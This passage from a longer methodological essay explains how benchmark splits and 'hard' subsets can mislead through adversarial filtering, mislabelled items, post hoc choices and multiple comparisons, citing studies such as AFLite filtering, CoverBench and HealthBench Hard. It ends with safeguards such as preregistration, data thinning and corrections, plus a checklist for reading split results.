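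The correction also weakened a second finding, that accuracy had risen faster on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet, which had looked like evidence that researchers had not overfitted the old test. Before the correction, a one-point gain on ImageNet went with a 1.13-point gain on ImageNet-v2. The corrected figure is 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so accuracy seems to have improved at about the same rate on both.

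Replacing an old test set with a new one matched on agreement tiers carries the same risk. Suppose the old comments came from ordinary posts and the new ones come from posts that users reported. An evaluator could take 600 comments with 5–0 votes, 250 with 4–1 and 150 with 3–2 from each source, and the new set would still be more contested. Models would score lower on it, and someone might mistakenly conclude that the models had memorised the old comments.

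To correct for this bias, an evaluator can choose items with one group of votes and describe them with another. With ten votes per comment, the evaluator can use five to sort the comments into tiers and the other five to report how much people agree in each tier. If the second five show more disagreement in the new test set than in the old one, the test sets don't match, even if they seemed to match on the first five. The evaluator can then reweight the items, as Engstrom and colleagues did, or collect more votes.

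### Choosing items that a model got wrong

Builders also make tests harder by keeping the items that models fail on, but some of those failures are due to chance. In an extreme case, 1,000 questions might be equally hard, with a model having an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. The roughly 200 questions it failed would look like a hard subset because it scored zero on them, but on a second run it would get about 80% of them right. Real questions differ in difficulty, so a subset chosen this way will be harder than average, but less so than the first run suggests.

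The most thorough test of this kind of selection comes from Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used a filtering method called AFLite with each of 18 language models in turn, from a tiny relative of BERT to large versions of DeBERTa, one of the best models of the time. The method works as follows:

1. Train the filtering model briefly on the task and use it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
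2. Train many simple classifiers on those numbers, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. Remove the test items that most of the simple classifiers get right.
4. Repeat with the remaining data until a round removes few items.

The first round of filtering usually removed more than half of the test items. Phang and colleagues then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining items. Most of the models had scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test of sentence pairs. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score 33%. The effect on SNLI was similar. On two multiple-choice tests of common sense, which the models were still far from solving, filtering lowered scores less and stronger models still tended to rank higher.

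On MNLI and SNLI, the order of the models changed with the choice of filter. With a strong filter, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so neighbours in the ranking were roughly half a point apart on average, and a few items could reorder them. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that unstable rankings are to be expected when every model is close to guessing. In either case, the ranking is of little use for choosing a model.

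The penalty for the filtering model's relatives is too consistent to be due to chance. When Phang and colleagues filtered with a model and then tested a copy trained from the same starting point, the copy usually fell several places in the ranking. The only exceptions were among the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no copy rose. The penalty also appeared in ANLI, for which people wrote sentence pairs to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored well below 33% on the pairs from those rounds. Guessing would give about 33%, so RoBERTa-Large's score mostly reflects how the builders chose the pairs.

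### Why model errors gather wrong labels

Agreement among the remaining items also fell as the filtering model improved, although the items removed in the first round had high agreement whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Some of the labels must be poor, since the new votes in ChaosNLI overturned many of MNLI's bare-majority labels.

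Selecting items on model errors would collect mislabelled items even if the builder had no annotator votes, because a model that answers a mislabelled item correctly is marked wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, 50 of which have the wrong gold label, and a builder keeps every item on which a model's answer differs from the gold label. The builder then keeps every mislabelled item that the model answered correctly.

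| How often the filtering model gives the true answer | Sound items kept | Mislabelled items kept | Share of subset mislabelled | Score of a perfect model on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 40 | 17% | 83% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% | 68% |
| 98% | 19 | 49 | 72% | 28% |

In every row of the table, 5% of the full test's labels are wrong. As the filtering model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but nearly all the mislabelled items stay in the subset. With the best model, most of the "hard" items are mislabelled, and a model that always gave the true answer would score 28% on this subset. The problem is worst when models have nearly solved a test, which is also when builders are most tempted to make a hard subset.

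### How CoverBench avoided using mistakes

For *CoverBench*, Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) wanted difficult items that were correctly labelled. The task is to judge whether a claim is true according to a long document, such as a financial report with tables. They selected 733 items from about 7,000 candidates by applying two rules instead of searching for ordinary model errors.

Under the first rule, Jacovi and colleagues kept claims that at least two models got wrong when shown only the claim and not the document. Without the document, a model usually cannot work out the answer, so a wrong response is weak evidence about whether the gold label is correct. A right response could be luck, but the model may also have memorised the item or inferred the answer from the claim's wording.

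The second rule keeps items on which two models of similar ability disagreed. One model must be right and the other wrong, so each item separates at least those two, and the builder can find such items without gold labels.

These rules should select far fewer wrong labels than a search for model errors would, but they can still select some. A model may have learned in training that a claim is true. If the gold label is "false", the first rule counts the model's correct answer as an error, which makes the item more likely to be kept. Models' answers may also differ more often on ambiguous claims, which annotators are more likely to mislabel. Jacovi and colleagues therefore checked ten items from each source dataset by hand. They dropped one source because of its wrong labels and reported at most one error in ten for each dataset in the test.

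Models scored only three to seven macro-F1 points lower on the selected items than on a random subset. Four of the models in the results table had been used to help choose items or write false claims. Jacovi and colleagues mark those models' scores as unreliable, which few other test-set builders do.

### HealthBench Consensus and HealthBench Hard

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 medical conversations, has one subset based on agreement among physicians and another based on difficulty for models. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the responses, and another language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a response meets each one. A criterion can add or subtract up to ten points, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum possible.

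HealthBench's Consensus subset contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one of 34 criteria that physicians had validated as a group. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the Hard subset as 1,000 conversations identified as especially difficult for the leading models of the time.

Physicians can agree on a criterion and still disagree about whether a response meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a response met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them. The data cover 34 criteria, apparently the same ones that define the Consensus subset. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on whether a response should have asked for more information. An evaluator who wants items with reliable answers would also have to select for agreement about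 the responses.

The Hard subset could also contain a disproportionate number of disputed judgments, because a conversation may score low if the models answered badly, the criteria were questionable or GPT-4.1 applied them wrongly. One conversation in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper concerns a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed that won't stop. The response earned seven points for recommending fluids but lost ten for not telling the user to call for help, so it totalled −3 out of a possible 25 and received a score of zero. The user was evidently a clinician already treating the patient, so physicians could reasonably disagree about how serious that omission was.

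As of February 2026, GPT-5 was the best general-purpose model in Ravichandran and colleagues' comparison, scoring 0.46 on the Hard subset. GPT-5.1 scored 0.40 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.42. Older models from other companies scored much lower, with 0.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.23 for Grok 3. Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct, whose own medical assistant scored 0.68. The assistant can search the medical literature before it answers, so its lead doesn't come from the underlying language model alone.

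GPT-5's lead over the older models is also hard to interpret. GPT-5 is probably better, but if the builders picked the conversations partly for the older models' low scores, they also selected for those models' bad luck without doing the same for GPT-5. If someone ran the older models again on the same conversations, any increase in their scores would be an estimate of that luck.

### A hard subset that was barely harder

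Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, test whether models can find the wrong steps in written medical reasoning. Their main score, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. From 6,500 test questions, they chose a hard subset of 700 that met four conditions:

- Each wrong step contained only one type of error.
- GPT-4o-mini had failed to answer the original medical question in all eight attempts.
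- The error left the final answer unchanged.
- The severity score, calculated by a fixed rule, was among the lowest.

Nine leading models lost an average of only 1.5 points on the subset. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.4 to 72.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most, at 3.5 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score did not change. Zheng and colleagues call the subset "not a uniformly harder split".

One likely reason is that the second condition measures a different task. GPT-4o-mini had to answer a medical question, while the models under test had to check somebody else's reasoning. A question about a rare disease may be very hard to answer, but a contradiction between two steps of the reasoning is easy to spot. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than the nine models, so its failures are a poor guide to theirs. Because of these differences, the subset at least avoids the worst of the problem with wrong labels.

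Even the 1.5 points may not reflect difficulty. The severity score depends partly on how many steps the error disrupts, so choosing items with low scores probably leaves fewer wrong steps per item, and F1 depends on the share of steps that are wrong. Suppose a model catches 79% of wrong steps and accepts 74% of correct ones. If the share of wrong steps falls from 34% to 25%, its PRMScore drops by nearly three points even though its ability hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues could check this by reporting the share of wrong steps in the subset, or by separately comparing how often models miss wrong steps and reject correct ones.

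### When a hard subset is worth having

The argument for hard subsets is that models can no longer be usefully compared on a saturated test. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), who present a collection of 30 medical tests in *Medmarks*, note that leading models have largely mastered MultiMedQA, an older set of medical questions that mainly tests recall. In early 2026, models were still far from mastering HealthBench Hard. Phang and colleagues partly accept the argument, since their filtered sets were in fact harder for every strong model.

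A subset of an existing test makes differences easier to see, but it adds no evidence about which model is better. Suppose model C answers 970 of 1,000 questions correctly and model D answers 960, and both get the same 900 easy questions right. On the other 100, C scores 70% and D scores 60%, so C's lead grows from one point to ten. If C alone is right on 20 questions and D alone on 10, a paired test gives a z of 1.83 on both the subset and the full test, because the questions removed were ones that could not affect the comparison.

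However, checking the gold labels on 100 questions costs a tenth as much as checking them on 1,000, and it improves the comparison just as much. This saving is probably the best reason to make a hard subset, but only if the builder spends the money saved on new labels. The checkers should not see the models' answers, which might sway them. For questions on which people have good reasons to differ, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more votes and scoring models against the label distribution.

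A subset can also be so hard that every model does badly, and it may then separate them as poorly as one on which they all do well. In Warner and colleagues' tests, large models beat the smallest ones by 53 points on an easy test of medical codes (0.945 against 0.414), but by only about 14 points on MedXpertQA, which was about as hard for models as HealthBench Hard. Filtering until scores approach guessing, as on MNLI, goes too far.

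The models used to select the items should not be among those compared. Using several unrelated models reduces the penalty for any one model family, but Phang and colleagues point out that it wouldn't remove the excess of low-agreement items. With enough models, a builder can divide them into two groups by developer, select the items that the first group fails on and publish scores only for the second. If the second group scores much higher on these items than the first, the difference measures how much of the apparent difficulty came from the selection. The builder should fix the selection rule before seeing the second group's scores, and should report the full test alongside the subset.

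## Choosing the split before seeing the scores

A split is post hoc if the evaluator chose its rule after seeing how models did on the test set. The rule may be sensible, but there are usually several sensible rules, and an evaluator who knows the results can easily drift towards the one that gives the most interesting answer.

In the invented example, model A does better on clear comments and model B on contested ones. An evaluator could classify the 250 comments with 4–1 votes as either clear or contested.

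| Votes that count as clear | A's lead on clear comments | z | B's lead on contested comments | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 3.0 points | 2.11 | 5.5 points | 1.81 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 0.9 points | 0.65 | 8.0 points | 1.45 |

Under the first rule, A is significantly better on clear comments. Under the second, neither lead is significant. Both rules are easy to defend.

### How the choices multiply

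Suppose an evaluator can rank comments by label entropy, labelling time or other models' errors, can call the top tenth, fifth or third "hard", and can keep or drop comments that lack context. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible splits, and sorting the annotators into two or three groups adds two more. If the evaluator tests one difference per split at the 5% level, the splits are independent and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one significant result is

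1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Splits of the same test set share items, so the true chance of at least one false result is usually lower than 64%. On average, one of the 20 tests will still give a false result. The false gaps can also be large. Across 20 separate strata of 150 comments each, two equally good models that score about 64% would typically differ by 12 points in the stratum where the gap is largest.

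*ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that running only one test doesn't avoid the problem if the evaluator chose that test based on the results. An evaluator who tests only sarcastic comments because B did well on them would have tested rhetorical questions if B had done well on those instead.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates close to a number one has just seen. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

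The choice of test data alone can change which model wins. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, and found six different winners. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a worthless method that beat a standard baseline on all 20 datasets shown, because its inventors had picked those 20. Outsiders can't tell whether a team chose its datasets before or after seeing the results.

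### Two ways to define explicit abuse

In *On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance*, Lopez Long, O'Neil and Kübler (2021) studied a common split in abusive-language research. Explicit abuse includes slurs and threats, while implicit abuse works through stereotypes and insinuation. Researchers often call an abusive post explicit if it contains a word from a list. Lopez Long and colleagues classified posts by reading them, then applied three word lists to the ones they considered abusive. They used two samples of posts, one random and one from searches for controversial topics.

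| Rule | Explicit share, controversial topics | Explicit share, random sample |
|---|---|---|
| List of 151 words | 47% | 35% |
| List of 551 words | 76% | 67% |
| Experts' reading | 80% | 70% |
| List of 2,989 words | 93% | 92% |

The 551-word list and the experts found similar shares of explicit abuse, but often in different posts. On controversial topics, the list labelled as explicit 76% of the experts' explicit posts and 75% of their implicit posts. In the random sample, both figures were 67%. The list's labels therefore gave almost no information about the experts' labels.

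The choice of rule also changed the results for a classifier. The table shows the share of abusive posts it caught.

| Rule | Controversial topics, explicit | Controversial topics, implicit | Random sample, explicit | Random sample, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' reading | 6.1% | 4.0% | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| List of 551 words | 6.4% | 2.5% | 13.5% | 10.0% |

The gap between explicit and implicit abuse was 2 points on controversial topics and 8 in the random sample under the experts' rule, but about 4 points in both under the word list. An evaluator could conclude from the experts' rule that implicit abuse is a particular problem in ordinary posts, or from the word list that it is a modest problem everywhere. Some of the difference may be chance, since the experts found only 402 implicit posts in the two samples together. The classifier did better on explicit abuse in all four comparisons,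 so that finding doesn't depend on which rule is used.

### Annotator groups made from chance

An evaluator can also create annotator groups where none exist. Suppose 100 annotators each have a 30% chance of calling any comment offensive, and each labels 50 comments. By luck, some will flag 10 comments and others 20. If the evaluator splits the annotators at the median, the "strict" half will have flagged about 35% of their comments and the "lenient" half about 25%. A standard test of this 10-point gap gives a z of about 8. If everyone then labels 50 new comments, both halves will flag about 30%.

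The false gap also appears in model scores. A program that always answers "not offensive" would match 75% of the lenient half's original labels and 65% of the strict half's. Someone could report that the program serves strict annotators badly, although the annotators are all the same.

*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) demonstrates the general problem with 2,000 simulated datasets that contained no real groups. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide each dataset into three groups, then tested whether two of them differed. The standard test gave far too many false positives.

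Clustering half of the observations and testing the other half did not solve the problem. In the annotator example, an evaluator who set the dividing line with 50 annotators would still have to sort the other 50 by the labels those annotators gave, and the gap of about 10 points would reappear.

Gao and colleagues propose a different p-value, based on how often chance would produce such a large difference among datasets that yield the same clusters. This controls false positives without setting any data aside, though it may miss some real differences. Their method assumes normally distributed measurements, so it doesn't directly suit yes-or-no labels.

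### Write the rule down before running models

The first safeguard is to register the split by publishing a dated description of it before running any models. The description should state which vote counts fall in each tier, how ties are treated, which items are excluded, which score is used and which comparison will be tested. Another person should be able to apply it to the raw votes and get the same strata.

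Vaccaro proposes a registration form for experiments with AI agents that requires researchers to disclose what they tried beforehand and to plan for contingencies. For a split, the disclosure would include any model scores they have already seen on the test set. A contingency plan could be to merge the 3–2 and 4–1 tiers if fewer than 100 comments split 3–2. That decision depends only on the votes, so the scores can't influence it.

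Registration takes planning, and an evaluator may later think of a better rule. Vaccaro allows changes if researchers disclose and justify them. Horton and colleagues see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep searching until something works. This applies even more to splits, since an evaluator can try another one without running the model again.

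In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of language models' statements about themselves, the researchers developed their claims on one part of the data, wrote down the expected direction and size of each result, and then scored the test part once. Nine of the 13 outcomes came out exactly as specified. The written record lets readers see that the other four did not. Without it, the researchers could have reworded those four predictions to fit the results.

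However, researchers can easily test existing models in private and register afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest running the registered analysis on the first suitable model released after registration. They tried this with 20 models, 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and two tasks with no real effect to find. In one task, models compared the calories in pairs of daily food logs, where the second day had no real tendency to be lower. In 44 cases, a model still chose the second day at least 53% of the time, but in 32 of those cases the next model did not do so under the same settings.

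The other 12 cases are 27% of the total, close to the 24% of all food-task results that reached 53%. A setting that had "worked" on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. The average wait for a new model was fairly short, at 14.5 days. But the method can only test whether a pattern found in existing models also appears in a new one, so it can't settle which of two existing models is better on contested comments.

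### Sort with half the labels and score with the other half

For annotator groups, the evaluator can divide each person's labels rather than the people. In the example of 100 identical annotators, the evaluator would use 25 labels from each person to form the groups and the other 25 to compare them. The groups would differ by about 15 points on the labels used to form them, but on average they would not differ on the rest.

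*Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) gives the statistical basis for this. Suppose an annotator has flagged 15 of 50 comments and the evaluator draws 25 of the 50 labels at random. The number flagged in each half is independent of the number in the other if the labels are independent and equally likely to be "offensive". The method also works for the votes on one comment, but it can't divide a single vote.

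*Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) stresses that the two parts must be independent to prevent false positives. If an annotator labelled several comments from one heated thread, the evaluator should keep those comments in the same half.

Using separate labels to sort the annotators and to score them makes the sorting less accurate. Suppose half of the annotators really flag 25% of comments and the others 35%, a gap of 10 points. If we sort and score with the same 50 labels per annotator, the measured gap is about 13 points. If we sort with 25 of those labels, about 29% of the annotators land in the wrong group, and the other 25 labels show a gap of only about 4 points. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) describes the same trade-off for data splitting in general, which needs no special assumptions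 but makes real effects harder to detect.

Lowmanstone and colleagues used the training labels to measure how much each annotator disagreed with others, and held-out labels to measure the models' errors.

### Choose on past runs and test on later ones

If the split depends on which items models get wrong, the evaluator can choose it with older results and test it on newer ones. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents, AI systems that fix reported bugs by reading and editing code. Developers want to check each update on a small part of a benchmark because a full run is expensive. The paper compares 76 ways of choosing that part, using earlier runs to choose it and strictly later runs to test it.

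In one set of comparisons, the agent stayed the same but the underlying model changed. A typical random subset of 10% of the tasks was off by as much as 13.8 points on a later run. Balancing the subset by how often the agent had solved each task before reduced this to 9.6 points. Keeping that balance and choosing the tasks on which the agent's behaviour had been most typical reduced it to 8.6 points.

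Some subsets also gave very misleading scores on the later runs. A later model solved all 12 tasks in one subset, which had been balanced by past results, but only 43% of the full set. Testing that subset on the runs used to create it would probably have missed this.

Ayyad and colleagues chose the tasks using earlier runs, so scores from later runs could not influence that choice. But they compared all 76 methods on the same later runs, so the best method's margin may include some luck. They corrected for multiple comparisons and warned that overlap among their simulated test sets makes the p-values too low. When the agent changed, the best method's advantage in average error disappeared once the subset reached 20% of the tasks.

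This safeguard requires a history of full runs. A later model may still do unusually badly if it comes from the same family as the models used for selection, as in the filtering experiments by Phang and colleagues.

### Correct for the number of splits

An evaluator who tests several splits can require stronger evidence for each. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends two corrections. Bonferroni divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. Holm's method, which Lowmanstone and Ayyad both used, compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold.

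Suppose five splits give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. Without a correction, four are significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm keeps two and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all four. The evaluator should therefore choose the correction in advance too.

With 20 splits, a Bonferroni correction raises the required z from 1.96 to 3.02. On 150 contested comments, the difference between two models would have to be about 17 points instead of 11 to be significant. To keep the same chance of detecting a real difference, the evaluator would need nearly twice as many comments.

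Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when splits overlap heavily. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, instead use the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, to bound the performance gaps for all groups in a collection at once. No correction accounts for splits that the evaluator tried but didn't count.

### Report every split and label the exploratory ones

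The evaluator should publish every split beside the total score, including those that showed no difference. This requires only extra space, although it may weaken the headline result. In the invented example, it means publishing both rows of the first table. Vaccaro points out that releasing the code isn't enough, because others can then repeat the final analysis but can't see the abandoned ones.

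Splits chosen after seeing the scores belong under a separate heading. Lowmanstone and colleagues tested two stated hypotheses and put further checks in a section called "Post Hoc Analysis". They reported that the data did not support one of the hypotheses, instead of replacing it with one that fit them.

Exploratory analysis is still useful, and a rule that allowed only planned analyses would discourage it. Lopez Long and colleagues read 1,000 random posts and noticed that crowd workers had marked harmless profanity as abuse, including in a favourable review of a ramen restaurant. This led them to re-examine 3,456 posts with abusive labels, and they agreed with only 46% of those labels.

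*No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) notes that researchers still debate how well registration suits exploratory work. A sensible compromise is to explore freely and then register the best idea for a test on new labels. The evidence needed depends on how it will be used. If a post hoc split suggests that a moderation model removes reclaimed slurs, its developers should look at those comments straight away, because doing so takes little effort. They would need better evidence before announcing that a competitor's model has the problem. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) similarly argues that audits of medical models can show where to investigate but can't establish by themselves that a model is biased.

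### A checklist for reading split results

1. Look for a dated rule and a list of the model scores its authors had already seen. If there is neither, treat the result as exploratory.
2. Count the splits, including different cut-offs, numbers of groups and exclusions. Check that any correction covers all of them.
3. Try the nearest reasonable alternative, such as moving the 4–1 items to the other side of the line. A result that disappears needs confirmation.
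4. Check that every item has the same number of votes and that the strata have similar shares of each label. If the shares differ, F1 scores aren't comparable.
5. Find the number of items in each stratum and the margin of error. For a claim that one model is better, look for a paired test on the same items.
6. Find out whether the same labels both formed the annotator groups and measured the gap between them. If so, ask for the gap on separate labels.
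7. Check whether any of the models under test, or their close relatives, helped to select the hard items. Ignore those models' scores on that stratum.
8. Before blaming a model for a low score on contested items, look for fresh labels or a human score on the same items.
9. Compare the strata with the total score, and check that the total uses the mix of items the model will meet in practice.
10. See whether the evaluators published each annotator's labels and each model's answer to every item. With those, a reader can try the other splits.
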